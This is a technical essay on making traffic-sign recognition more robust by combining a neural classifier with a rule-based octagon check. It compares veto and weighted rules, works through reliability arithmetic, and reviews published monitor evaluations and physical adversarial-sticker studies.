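Both theorems assume that the classifier and the detectors make independent errors, given the true class and whether someone has manipulated the image. This is rarely true in traffic, because blur, snow or a bad crop can make several of them wrong at once.

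Suppose snow covers the edge of a stop sign and much of its red face but leaves the word readable. With the weights in the example, the missing octagon and red color subtract 5 points, the classifier and the word add 4.5, and the system rejects "stop" with a score of −0.5. But the snow caused both failures, so the missing red adds little information once the octagon is missing. If the system subtracted only the octagon's 3 points, the score would be 1.5 and it would report a stop sign.

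Fitting all the weights together can correct this double counting by giving smaller weights to detectors that usually fail together, but only if the training images contain such failures. Gürel and colleagues simulated attacks by flipping only the main classifier's answer, so none of these attacks misled the classifier and the detectors at the same time.

Their detectors also have much in common. All 18 begin with GrabCut, a conventional algorithm that separates an object from its background, and 17 use the same network design as the main classifier. If GrabCut merges a stop sign with a red van behind it, the border and lettering detectors both receive the wrong pixels.

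### The traffic-sign experiments

The experiments covered 12 of the 43 GTSRB classes, with 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images, each reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Every class had one permissive and one preventive rule. All the preventive rules used the border. Six classes, including stop, yield and priority road, had a border that no other class in the set shared, so their permissive rules used the border too. The permissive rules for the other six used the sign's content, such as digits or an arrow.

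Choosing only 12 classes made the rules easier to write. The roadworks sign was one of the six with a unique border only because the set had no other upward-pointing warning triangles. In the full benchmark, a rule that a red triangle means roadworks would usually be wrong.

All 18 auxiliary detectors were neural networks. To detect an octagon, the program used GrabCut to find the sign, kept only the border pixels, and passed them to a small CNN trained to recognise octagonal borders. Gürel and colleagues suggest traditional computer vision as one way to build an octagon detector, but their results don't show how well a rule-based shape check would perform in place of the CNN.

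They got around the conflict between strict and lenient shape checks by training two octagon networks. Training heavily penalised false octagons in the network for the permissive rule and missed octagons in the network for the preventive rule. A designer could do the same with a rule-based check by setting two thresholds on one measurement.

The table gives some of the 2021 results for the ordinary version of the main classifier, in percent correct.

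| Test images | Classifier alone | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.38 | 98.28 |
| Attack changing each pixel by up to 8 of 255 steps | 43.13 | 71.76 |
| Attack changing each pixel by up to 32 steps | 3.63 | 26.13 |
| Artificial snow placed to mislead the classifier, stronger setting | 24.54 | 53.22 |
| Ordinary simulated fog | 76.23 | 78.14 |
| Altered contrast | 57.61 | 72.43 |
| Altered brightness | 85.52 | 89.58 |
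| Stickers added digitally to 40 stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 |

The gains under attack are large. With the stickers, the classifier recognised 2 of the 40 stop signs and the full pipeline recognised 35. Against pixel changes of up to 8 steps, the ordinary classifier with rules reached 71.76% accuracy, the same as adversarial training (training on attacked images) without rules. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images to 93.72%, while the rules reduced it only to 98.28%. Using both gave 81.58% on attacked images and 96.79% on clean ones.

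On clean images, the rules lower accuracy from 99.38% to 98.28%, which nearly triples the number of errors, from 24 to about 67 out of 3,888. If nearly all the signs a car passes are clean, the rules would cause more errors than they prevent.

These tests also favoured the rules, because the attacker had full knowledge of the main classifier but did not target the detectors. In another test, the attacker trained a substitute network to imitate the whole pipeline and attacked the substitute. At 8 steps, the pipeline's accuracy was 76.18%, compared with 60.52% for the classifier alone.

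In fog that wasn't designed to fool the classifier, the rules added less than two percentage points, as one would expect when the same fog obscures the sign for every detector. The comparison with the pixel attacks isn't exact, because the fog test used different weights. Contrast changes also affect the whole image, yet the rules still added almost 15 points there.

These figures are accuracies over the 12 classes, except for the one from the sticker test, which contained only stop signs. The results therefore don't show how many false stops the rules prevented or how many correct "stop" answers they overturned.

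### From average accuracy to certified answers

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer for a particular image. The accuracy bound concerns averages, so it provides no such proof. Gürel and colleagues note that existing certificates cover only small changes.

Because the weighted rule is a sum, an engineer can use certificates for individual detectors to certify the final answer. In the example, a clear stop sign that the classifier reads correctly has a score of 4.5. Suppose the engineer has certified the three detectors, but not the classifier, against changes of up to 2 brightness steps. Such a change can at worst flip the classifier's answer, which subtracts 4 points and leaves 0.5, so the system still reports the sign.

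If the octagon detector has no certificate either, the worst score is −2.5 and the guarantee no longer holds. Even then, no single flipped output can make the weighted rule miss this sign, whereas the veto rule misses it if the output of either the classifier or the shape check is flipped.

### Building the features into the classifier

In KEMLP, the main classifier still uses the whole image. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues remove that classifier and determine the class entirely from separate features, which they call concepts. They trained an independent network for each of 44 concepts, including "octagonal shape", "red main colour" and "number 5". The simplest version of their system picks the class whose list of concepts is closest to the networks' outputs.

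Every concept has the same weight here, so one failure rarely decides the answer. A stop sign and a no-entry sign differ in at least four concepts: the octagon, the circle, the word and the horizontal bar. If the octagon network fails, the image is still closer to "stop" than to "no entry".

The yield sign was less distinct at first because a single concept covered all triangles. It differed from most warning signs only by the warning's symbol, so a system that missed the symbol would classify the warning sign as "yield". Heidemann and colleagues fixed this by splitting the concept into upward-pointing and downward-pointing triangles, so that the signs differed by three concepts instead of one. They could find the problem and test the fix before training any of the networks.

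The system classified 97.66% of the GTSRB test set correctly, and 97.83% after extra training data for four weak concepts. Heidemann and colleagues don't report results for a conventional network trained under the same conditions, but other networks have exceeded 99% on this test set. They compared yes-or-no outputs with graded ones from 0 to 1. Rounding the outputs to yes or no reduced the accuracy of the closest-class method from 97.66% to 96.01%, which means about 208 more misclassified images. A random forest lost about half a percentage point and a single decision tree lost nothing, so graded evidence helps only if the method that combines it can use it.

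The concept network for the word "stop" was the most accurate, at 99.996% on a measure that gives equal weight to images with the feature and images without it. On benchmark images, the lettering may therefore be better extra evidence than the outline, although a network has to learn to read it. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that methods other than AI could detect some concepts, and a rule-based octagon check would be an obvious candidate.

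*Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (Ditzel, Jaziri and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that begins with two fixed calculations. One divides each pixel's red and green values by its total brightness, which largely removes the effect of shadows. The other describes the texture around each pixel by recording which of its neighbours are at least as bright. A separate branch of the network processes each result, and a final part combines the branches' outputs.

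With the full training set, the best combination classified 98.16% of images correctly and the plain CNN 98.62%, a difference within the variation between training runs. The fixed calculations helped most when training images were scarce. With five images per class, a combined version reached 79.84% and the plain CNN 76.16%. Ditzel and colleagues describe this version as consistently better when data are limited, but in their detailed results it is slightly behind the plain CNN at 50 and 100 images per class.

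They also tried weighting each pixel by how reliable its colour or texture was. This cut the accuracy of a network using colour alone from 90.14% to 69.0%. The weighting discounted grey, white and black pixels because their colour is unreliable, but those pixels form most of the digits and symbols. Weights can discount evidence that the classifier needs, so a designer should test them on the actual task.

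Neither calculation outputs a shape label, such as "octagon", that an engineer could read or a veto could use. The features may improve the classifier, but they don't provide a separate check on it.

### Choosing between a weight and a veto

A weighted rule should lose fewer real stop signs than a veto. If the classifier reads 100 stop signs correctly and the octagon detector misses 30 of them, the veto rule loses all 30. With the weights in the example, and assuming the red-face detector works, the weighted rule loses only those of the 30 on which the word detector also fails. If the word detector misses one word in ten, independently of the octagon detector, the weighted rule loses 3 signs. If the same blur hides both the outline and the word, it could lose close to 30. Gürel and colleagues did not test a veto on their images, so the size of the advantage on real signs is unknown.

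The false-stop rate is easier to bound with a veto. If the shape check finds an octagon on 2% of signs that aren't stop signs, the system can make a false stop on at most 2% of them, however badly the network performs and even if both fail on the same signs. A weighted rule has no such limit unless a missing octagon outweighs all other evidence, because the classifier and the other detectors can together outweigh it and produce a false stop.

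The veto rule is also easier to inspect. An engineer can list all 16 combinations of the four outputs in the example and check each result. KEMLP's 17 yes-or-no detectors have 131,072 combinations, not counting the classifier's answer or the digits. Retraining the classifier changes its error rates, so the developers have to refit and retest the weights, while the veto rule stays the same.

A designer can get some of the benefit of both approaches by making the octagon's weight depend on the sign's size in the image. On a sign 24 pixels wide, a detector with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$ would have a weight of 3, and clear lettering could outweigh a missing octagon. If both error rates fell to 1% on a sign 200 pixels wide, the weight would be 9.2, well above the 4.5 that the other evidence can supply. The shape check would then act as a veto at close range, where it can measure the outline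 properly, but would only lower the probability of "stop" at a distance.

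## Calculating what the shape check gains and costs

Whether the designer uses the shape check as a veto or a weight, its value depends on how it performs on the images that the classifier wrongly labels "stop" and on those that it correctly labels "stop". The check's average accuracy over all signs is a poor guide to its performance on the wrongly labeled images, which are few and unusual.

### Two formulas and an example

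Let $F$ be the number of false stops that the classifier makes alone, and $H$ the number of stop signs it reports correctly (its hits). Under the veto rule, these become

$$F_{\text{pair}}=F\times P(\text{octagon found}\mid\text{false stop})$$

$$H_{\text{pair}}=H\times P(\text{octagon found}\mid\text{hit})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Both probabilities are conditional on what the classifier did.

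These numbers are invented. A car passes 100,000 signs, of which 2,000 are stop signs and none of the other 98,000 is an octagon. The classifier makes 98 false stops and misses 20 stop signs, so it has 1,980 hits. The shape check wrongly finds an octagon on 5% of the other signs, and it fails to find the octagon on 5% of the hits.

If the classifier and the shape check made independent errors, the check would pass 5% of the 98 false stops, leaving about 5. But images that the classifier gets wrong are often of poor quality, so the shape check may get them wrong too. If it passes 40% of the false stops, 39 remain. In both cases the check also rejects 99 of the hits, so missed stops rise from 20 to 119.

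| | Classifier alone | Veto, independent errors | Veto, check passes 40% of false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stops | 98 | 5 | 39 |
| Missed stops | 20 | 119 | 119 |
| Total | 118 | 124 | 158 |

The designer could not determine which of the two veto columns applies by testing the shape check on ordinary signs. Only 98 of the 98,000 signs are false stops, so the check's average pass rate is close to 5% in both cases. The designer has to collect the classifier's false stops and run the check on those. Even then the estimate is rough, because 39 passes out of 98 are consistent with a true pass rate between about 30% and 50%.

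The other probability is easier to estimate. The classifier labels 99% of stop signs correctly, so the check will perform about as well on a random sample of stop signs as on the correctly labeled ones.

### How many missed stops a prevented false stop is worth

With the 40% figure, the veto prevents 59 false stops and causes 99 missed stops. It therefore reduces the total harm only if a false stop is at least 1.7 times as harmful as a missed one. In general, if the check passes a share $p$ of false stops and rejects a share $r$ of hits, and $c_F$ and $c_M$ are the average harm from a false stop and a missed stop, the veto pays when

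$$F(1-p)\,c_F>H\,r\,c_M$$

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, graded every confusion between GTSRB classes by severity. They put misreading a 60 km/h limit as "stop" and the reverse error in the highest of three levels. If the two errors do equal harm, the shape check in the example has to reject fewer than 3% of hits to be worth using. The threshold is this low because there are 20 hits for every false stop, and the check can wrongly reject any of them.

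The balance improves where stop signs are rare. If only 500 of the 100,000 signs were stop signs and the error rates stayed the same, the shape check would prevent about 60 false stops and cause 25 more missed stop signs. Whether the same pair is worthwhile or harmful could therefore depend on the country.

These sums assume that the car ignores any sign the system rejects. If the car slows down and checks more frames instead, it will recover some of the 99 lost stops, but fewer of the 59 prevented stops will count as gains, because the car still brakes a little for each.

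### What the reverse rule adds

The reverse rule can recover some of the 20 stop signs that the classifier missed. If the shape check finds the octagon on 60% of them, the system recovers 12. This rate is lower than the 95% for the signs the classifier caught, because signs that are hard for the classifier tend to be hard for the check too.

The rule would also slow the car needlessly whenever the check wrongly finds an octagon on another kind of sign. That happens on 5% of nearly 98,000 signs, which makes about 4,900 false alarms, or around 400 for each stop sign recovered.

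A stricter threshold for the reverse rule would cut false alarms to about 98 if the check wrongly found an octagon on only 0.1% of the other signs, but it would also recover fewer than 12 stop signs. Using both rules at the original threshold leaves 107 missed stop signs, because the reverse rule does not recover the 99 that the veto rejected.

### Common causes

The jump from 5 false stops to 39 doesn't require any direct link between the classifier and the shape check. It's enough that some images are harder than others for both. Suppose 5,000 of the 98,000 other signs are blurred:

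| | Clear | Blurred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs other than stop signs | 93,000 | 5,000 | 98,000 |
| Classifier's false stops | 34 | 64 | 98 |
| Share on which the check finds an octagon | 2% | 60% | 5% |
| False stops that remain | 1 | 38 | 39 |

Within each group, the classifier's errors are independent of the check's. Among blurred signs, for example, the check passes 60% of false stops and 60% of the other signs. But most false stops come from the blurred group, where the check is weak, so it passes 40% of false stops overall. Blur is a common cause, a single condition that makes both the classifier and the check fail.

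Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two channels, $A$ and $B$, that can both fail:

$$P(\text{both fail})=p_A\,p_B+\text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the average failure rates, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the rates for each kind of input. The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. In the example, multiplying the averages gives 5 joint failures per 100,000 signs, and the covariance adds another 35. An engineer who left out the covariance would underestimate the false stops by a factor of eight.

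If the shape check were strong on images the classifier often gets wrong and weak on those it usually gets right, the covariance in the formula would be negative, and the pair would do better than if their errors were independent. An octagon routine with a 60% error rate on blurred images is instead weak on images that are also hard for the classifier, so the covariance is positive and the pair does worse than it would with independent errors.

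### Why 30 frames are not 30 tests

A car's camera captures each sign in many frames, and the shape check's errors can be correlated across them. If the check passed a misread sign in 40% of frames, independently each time, the chance of ten passes in a row would be about 1 in 10,000. But if dirt on the edge of a round sign makes the check find an octagon, the check will probably find one in all ten frames.

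A standard formula gives the number of independent trials that $m$ related ones are worth when the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$:

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, 30 frames of the same sign are equivalent to about 1.2 independent frames. The frames after the first therefore add almost nothing to the evidence about how often the system misreads signs, although they can still help the car read that particular sign.

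Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, had the same problem with images of runways. Images of the same runway were so alike that splitting them at random would have put near-copies in both the training and validation sets. The researchers split the data by runway instead, which left 1,458 validation images of only five runways. For traffic signs, a designer should likewise count physical signs rather than frames and keep all frames of one sign on the same side of the split.

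### How many encounters a claim needs

Suppose a designer wants to claim that the error rate is below $p$. If the true rate were exactly $p$, the chance of $n$ independent encounters without an error would be $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Claimed error rate | Error-free encounters needed |
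|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

Each encounter used to measure missed stops must involve a different stop sign. If 2% of signs are stop signs, supporting a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 requires driving past about 150,000 signs. The average GTSRB class has about 294 test images, so even a perfect score on a class of that size supports only a claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, and a weaker claim if several images show the same sign.

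A single error raises the requirement from 3 divided by the claimed rate to about 4.7 divided by that rate. A system that only just meets its claim will nearly always make an error before it completes the test. To have an even chance of passing without an error, a system needs a true error rate below a quarter of the claimed rate.

Littlewood and Rushby consider this kind of testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, if the test contains each kind of situation as often as it occurs in real operation and the testers have a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A collection of sign images taken mostly in good weather would fail the first condition however large it was.

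Engineers who need lower rates usually test the channels separately and multiply the results. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for cameras that detect obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. Their design has three modules with two channels each, and the system falls back to a safe response unless all three modules agree. They calculate fewer than one hazard in 10 million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h. But the calculation assumes that the redundant parts are stochastically independent, which fog affecting all the cameras would undermine. The fallback also suits a train that can stop on its track better than a car with traffic behind it.

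### A complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is legitimate even though the same inputs may be difficult for both channels. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut the reactor down, so a shutdown fails only if both fail.

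Let $A$ be the complex channel and $B$ the simple one. A perfect channel, in their sense, contains no fault that could cause a critical failure, however long it runs. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $A$ fails when the reactor must shut down, and $p_B$ the probability that $B$ is not perfect. The argument has three steps.

- If $B$ is perfect, the system never fails, so a failure requires that $A$ fails and $B$ is imperfect.
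- If $B$ is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time $A$ does.
- Whether $B$ contains a fault somewhere is a fixed fact about its design. It gives no information about whether $A$ will fail on this particular occasion, so the two probabilities multiply.

$$P(\text{system fails})\le p_A\times p_B$$

The worst-case assumption already allows for every difficult input that the two channels might share, so the formula needs no covariance term to account for dependence. However, $p_B$ is the probability that the simple channel has any relevant fault at all, not a failure rate, so counting failures can't measure it. The evidence for it comes from proofs, inspection and failure-free tests. A single failure in testing refutes the claim that the channel is perfect.

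The product also assumes that the two probabilities are known. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about them, and one discovery can change both. If $A$ fails a test because the developers misunderstood what the system was for, the assessors will have doubts about $B$ as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for faults common to both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding or a shared sensor:

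$$P(\text{system fails})\le C+(1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates when there is no such common fault. If $C$ is 1 in 100,000, $P_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $P_B$ is 1 in 100, the bound is 2 in 100,000. Half of it comes from $C$, and improving either channel would not reduce that half. A related paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, considers a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

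For false stops, the veto rule has the same structure as the reactor's protection system, because the classifier and the shape check must both fail for one to occur. A missed stop occurs if either fails, so their failure probabilities add instead of multiplying.

Littlewood and Rushby account for false alarms in a second model, in which a simple monitor watches a complex channel and raises an alarm when the channel malfunctions. Only the monitor can cause false alarms. They suggest that a 1 in 1,000 probability that the monitor is imperfect is good enough for catching the channel's failures. For false alarms, they suggest a probability of about 1 in a million if an alarm has serious consequences, unless testing has shown that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise false alarms. Under the veto rule, a false alarm is the rejection of a real stop sign, which could cause a car to cross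 a junction without stopping.

### Can a shape check be perfect?

How confident engineers can be that the shape check is perfect depends on what it is supposed to do. Its specification might be "return 'octagon' if and only if the measured outline is within a stated tolerance of a regular octagon". The routine compares 160 distances with a stored series and applies a threshold. Engineers could prove that a program this small meets that specification, and 99% confidence that it is perfect seems reasonable.

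If the specification is "return 'octagon' if and only if a stop sign is there", the claim cannot hold. The back of a stop sign is also octagonal, and a branch across one corner can make the routine miss a stop sign that is there. When a round speed-limit sign is far enough away to be only 24 pixels wide, a routine with a tolerance of one pixel will accept it as an octagon and still fully meet the narrower specification.

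Littlewood and Rushby discuss an accident report that shows why this distinction matters. In 1997, an Airbus A300 on American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. An onboard monitor treated a roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data from one of the aircraft's electronic systems. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored property and the event it stands for varies from one occasion to the next, so engineers have to measure how reliable the match is and can't claim that it is perfect.

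Confusing the two specifications would make the invented example look far too good. The classifier makes a false stop on 1 in 1,000 of the other signs. Multiplying this rate by a 1% probability that the shape check is imperfect, and ignoring $C$, gives 1 in 100,000, or about one false stop in 98,000 signs. This is a valid bound on how often the system accepts "stop" when the measured outline is outside the tolerance. But the example has 39 false stops, and nearly all of them would come from images in which a correct program measures an outline within the tolerance.

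A designer can still use the result for the narrow claim. A proof would cover only the program, so the designer would still have to test how well "octagon within tolerance" matches "stop sign" at each image size. The 3-over-$p$ rule applies in full to that test.

### Three measures for a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for any routine that monitors a neural network. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work the system loses because of the monitor. To calculate them, the designer gives every outcome a safety score $R^S$ and a mission score $R^M$, then averages over $n$ test images:

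$$SG=\frac1n\sum_i\big(R^S_{\text{with}}-R^S_{\text{without}}\big)$$

$$RH=\frac1n\sum_i\big(R^S_{\text{ideal}}-R^S_{\text{with}}\big)$$

$$AC=\frac1n\sum_i\big(R^M_{\text{without}}-R^M_{\text{with}}\big)$$

"With" and "without" refer to the monitor, and "ideal" refers to a network that is always right. The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without the monitor.

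The results depend heavily on the scoring scheme. A common scheme subtracts one safety point for each error the monitor lets through and one availability point for each correct answer it rejects. The table scores the veto in the invented example under this scheme and under a second one, which counts a rejected stop sign as a safety failure because the car drives past it.

| Per 100,000 signs | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
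|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected stop sign costs availability | 59 | 59 | 99 |
| Rejected stop sign costs safety | −40 | 158 | 0 |

The veto halves the hazard under the common scheme but makes the car less safe under the second. The second scheme is closer to what happens on the road if the car has no other response to a rejected sign.

Guerin and colleagues found a similar reversal for a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 when they scored it by how many unsafe landing zones it caught. The gain fell to 0.108 when they scored it by the zone where the drone finally landed, because the monitor sometimes rejected the only good zone.

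Scoring single images can also hide losses that build up over time. In another of their experiments, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. Over 53 simulations with various image faults, the availability cost was 0.065 when they scored frames separately and 0.800 when they scored whole drives, because one false alarm ended the drive. The monitor prevented half of the accidents. The simulated car stopped instantly and never set off again, which exaggerates the availability cost. Still, if a check runs on every frame, a 1% false-alarm rate per frame can affect many more than 1% of journeys.

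The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes how to avoid this problem by simulating the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The designer can then count the accidents the monitor prevented and the times it intervened needlessly. For the shape check, the designer also needs to count the stop signs that the car ran only because of the check.

### What changes when the network is retrained

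Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply only to a particular network in particular conditions. The same monitor may perform quite differently with another network, including a retrained version of the original.

The table of clear and blurred signs shows why. Suppose retraining removes all 34 false stops on clear signs but none of the 64 on blurred ones. The classifier then makes a third fewer false stops, but the shape check passes 60% of the remaining 64, so the pair makes 38, compared with 39 before. The check now prevents 26 false stops instead of 59, and it still rejects 99 real stop signs.

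The pair can even get worse when the network improves. If the retrained network makes 80 false stops, down from 98, but all 80 are on blurred signs, the check passes 48 of them and the car makes more false stops than before. The shape check's program is unchanged and any proof about it still holds, but the check is now less useful.

A designer should therefore repeat the two conditional measurements after every retraining. This takes little work if the team has kept its recorded images, because it can run the new network on all of them, collect the new false stops and see which ones the shape check would pass. The recordings have to include enough bad weather and poor images, since the remaining errors will occur there.

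### Several networks instead of a shape check

The main alternative to a rule-based check is a second or third network. Gao and colleagues trained three on GTSRB: AlexNet, VGG16 and the more recent EfficientNetB0. They used half of the official test set to choose how much weight to give each network and the other half, about 6,300 images, to measure the results.

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors |
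|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Weighted average of the scores | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote was less accurate than the best network alone. If the three networks had made independent errors, at least two would have been wrong on 0.3% of images, or about 19. The vote was wrong on 2.1%, or about 134. The three networks evidently shared many of their errors, as did the networks that Cireşan and colleagues combined.

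The weighted average did better. It adds up the networks' softmax scores, giving more weight to networks that make fewer dangerous mistakes, so EfficientNetB0 had 57% of the total weight and AlexNet 13%. Severe errors fell from 17 to 11, but these are small numbers. When Gao and colleagues divided the test set differently for another experiment, the same method reduced severe errors only from 16 to 14. The gain was larger on deliberately manipulated images. Under one strong attack, the weighted average got 62% right, compared with 57% for the best single network. It made 48 severe errors, while each single network made at least 118.

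Extra networks have one clear advantage over a shape check. They can correct a wrong answer in any of the 43 classes, whereas the shape check can only cast doubt on a "stop" answer or suggest one. But they take much more computing time, and the argument from possible perfection doesn't apply to them, because no one can claim that a trained network is free of faults.

An octagon routine seems likely to share fewer errors with the classifier than a second classifier would when colours or lettering are misleading, because the routine ignores both. This seems unlikely when images are blurred or small. A designer can test both candidates on the classifier's false stops and its hits. If a second network accepted 50 of the 98 false stops and rejected 10 of the 1,980 hits, it would prevent 48 false stops, compared with 59 for the shape check, but would cause only 10 missed stops, compared with 99.

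## Testing the pair against attacks, weather and misleading signs

A test plan for the pair should include images that the classifier gets wrong in everyday use, as well as signs that someone has altered, objects that could be mistaken for signs, signs with damaged or hidden edges, and real octagons that do not tell this driver to stop. The table shows what to expect from each.

| Test images | Classifier | Shape check | Pair with the veto rule |
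|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with an altered face and an intact outline | Often a speed limit | Octagon | Reports a speed limit, because the veto does not apply |
| Another object that the network misreads | "Stop" | No octagon, if the object has another shape | Rejects "stop", correctly |
| Stop sign with a damaged or hidden edge | Usually "stop" | No octagon, or cannot tell | Rejects "stop", wrongly |
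| Octagon that does not apply to the driver, or applies in an unusual way | "Stop" | Octagon | Accepts "stop", rightly or wrongly |

Researchers have tested classifiers on many such images, as well as several complete cars. The last two columns are predictions from the rules, because none of those experiments included a rule-based octagon check.

### Altered signs with an intact outline

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put a printed poster or stickers on stop signs. They photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and filmed some from a moving car. They tested two CNNs, one trained on 17 kinds of US sign and the other on the GTSRB classes, with US stop signs in place of the German ones. The table gives the share of images in which the network output the speed limit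 the researchers intended.

| Change to the stop sign | Network | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole face | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB | 80% | 87.5% |

The US network classified the unaltered stop sign correctly every time. However, the researchers had full access to both networks and cropped every image by hand. With random crops, the art stickers produced the intended speed limit less often, in 70% of images for the US network and 60% for the other. The networks still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of those images, respectively. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that the stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time, which locate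 signs in a whole scene and classify them. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of the stickers did fool them.

The veto rule does not protect against these errors. With the stickers on the sign, the classifier outputs "80 km/h limit", a class the veto rule does not cover, so the system accepts the answer even if the shape check has found a perfect octagon.

The GTSRB network classified the stop sign as "80 km/h limit" in 12 of the 15 positions, as "keep right" in one, and correctly as "stop" in two. The veto rule would leave all 13 wrong answers in place, but the reverse rule could correct them wherever the shape check found the octagon. In nine of those 13 positions, the sign was turned by no more than 15°, so the shape check should have had little difficulty. In the other four, the sign was turned by 30° to 60°, which narrows the octagon so much that a shape check without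 a correction for angle would probably reject it.

All 15 positions were within 40 feet (12 metres) of the sign, which is late for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The films began at 250 feet (76 metres). At that distance, a sign of this size would be only 15 pixels wide in the earlier example's 1,500-pixel camera image, too small for the shape check to measure its corners. The reverse rule would therefore help only from partway through the approach. KEMLP's weighted rules recovered the correct label for most stop signs with digitally added stickers, but they relied on trained border detectors.

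*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign reader of one commercial car in real driving conditions. Attacks on small research networks don't provide this evidence about production cars. A stop-sign veto does not cover speed-limit signs.

A broader test gave a less alarming result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks, meant to stop a car from reporting a sign at all, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits. With two versions of each attack, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each three times at 5 mph in bright sunshine. In 28 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all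 three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Even a reverse rule might not have recovered those stop signs, because a shape check that relies on the detector's crop has nothing to examine when the detector misses the sign. The shape routine would have to search the camera image directly, as Loy and Barnes's voting method does. Still, a missed sign may not cause a crash, because a self-driving car can also detect cross traffic and brake for it, as Ismail (2026) points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*.

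### What a car's memory does to the rules

Wang and colleagues think the attacks did so badly partly because most of the cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability $q$ at each of $m$ independent moments, the two chances of success are

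$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden})=q^m\qquad P(\text{fake sign appears})=1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q=0.5$ and ten moments, the real sign stays hidden in 0.1% of approaches, while the fake one appears in 99.9%. Frames from a real road resemble each other, so the difference would be smaller there, but the fake sign would still appear more often than the real one stays hidden.

Single-image tests therefore don't show how adding a shape check affects errors in a car with a memory. Suppose the car stores "stop" as soon as the classifier and the shape check agree in one frame. One clear frame is then enough to register a real stop sign, which reduces missed stops, but one wrong frame is also enough to store a false stop. If the classifier keeps misreading a round board and the shape check wrongly finds an octagon in 5% of frames, the chance of at least one agreement in 30 independent frames is 79%. With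 the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, the 30 frames are equivalent to about 1.2 independent frames, and the chance is 6%.

The designer could require agreement in several frames before the car stores the sign, but that would cause some of the missed stops again. The test plan should therefore score the car's whole approach to a sign as well as single frames.

### Other objects read as "stop"

The veto rule is most useful when the network outputs "stop" for something with another shape. For example, when Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a right-turn warning sign, the US network output "stop" in 11 of 15 positions. This sign is a diamond in the United States, and a diamond is much easier than a circle to tell from an octagon. A shape check should therefore reject all 11 answers, although nobody has run one on these images.

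A score threshold would also have rejected the 11 "stop" classifications, since the highest score was 0.52 and most were below 0.4. A designer who credits the shape check with preventing a false stop should compare the pair with a classifier that already discards low scores.

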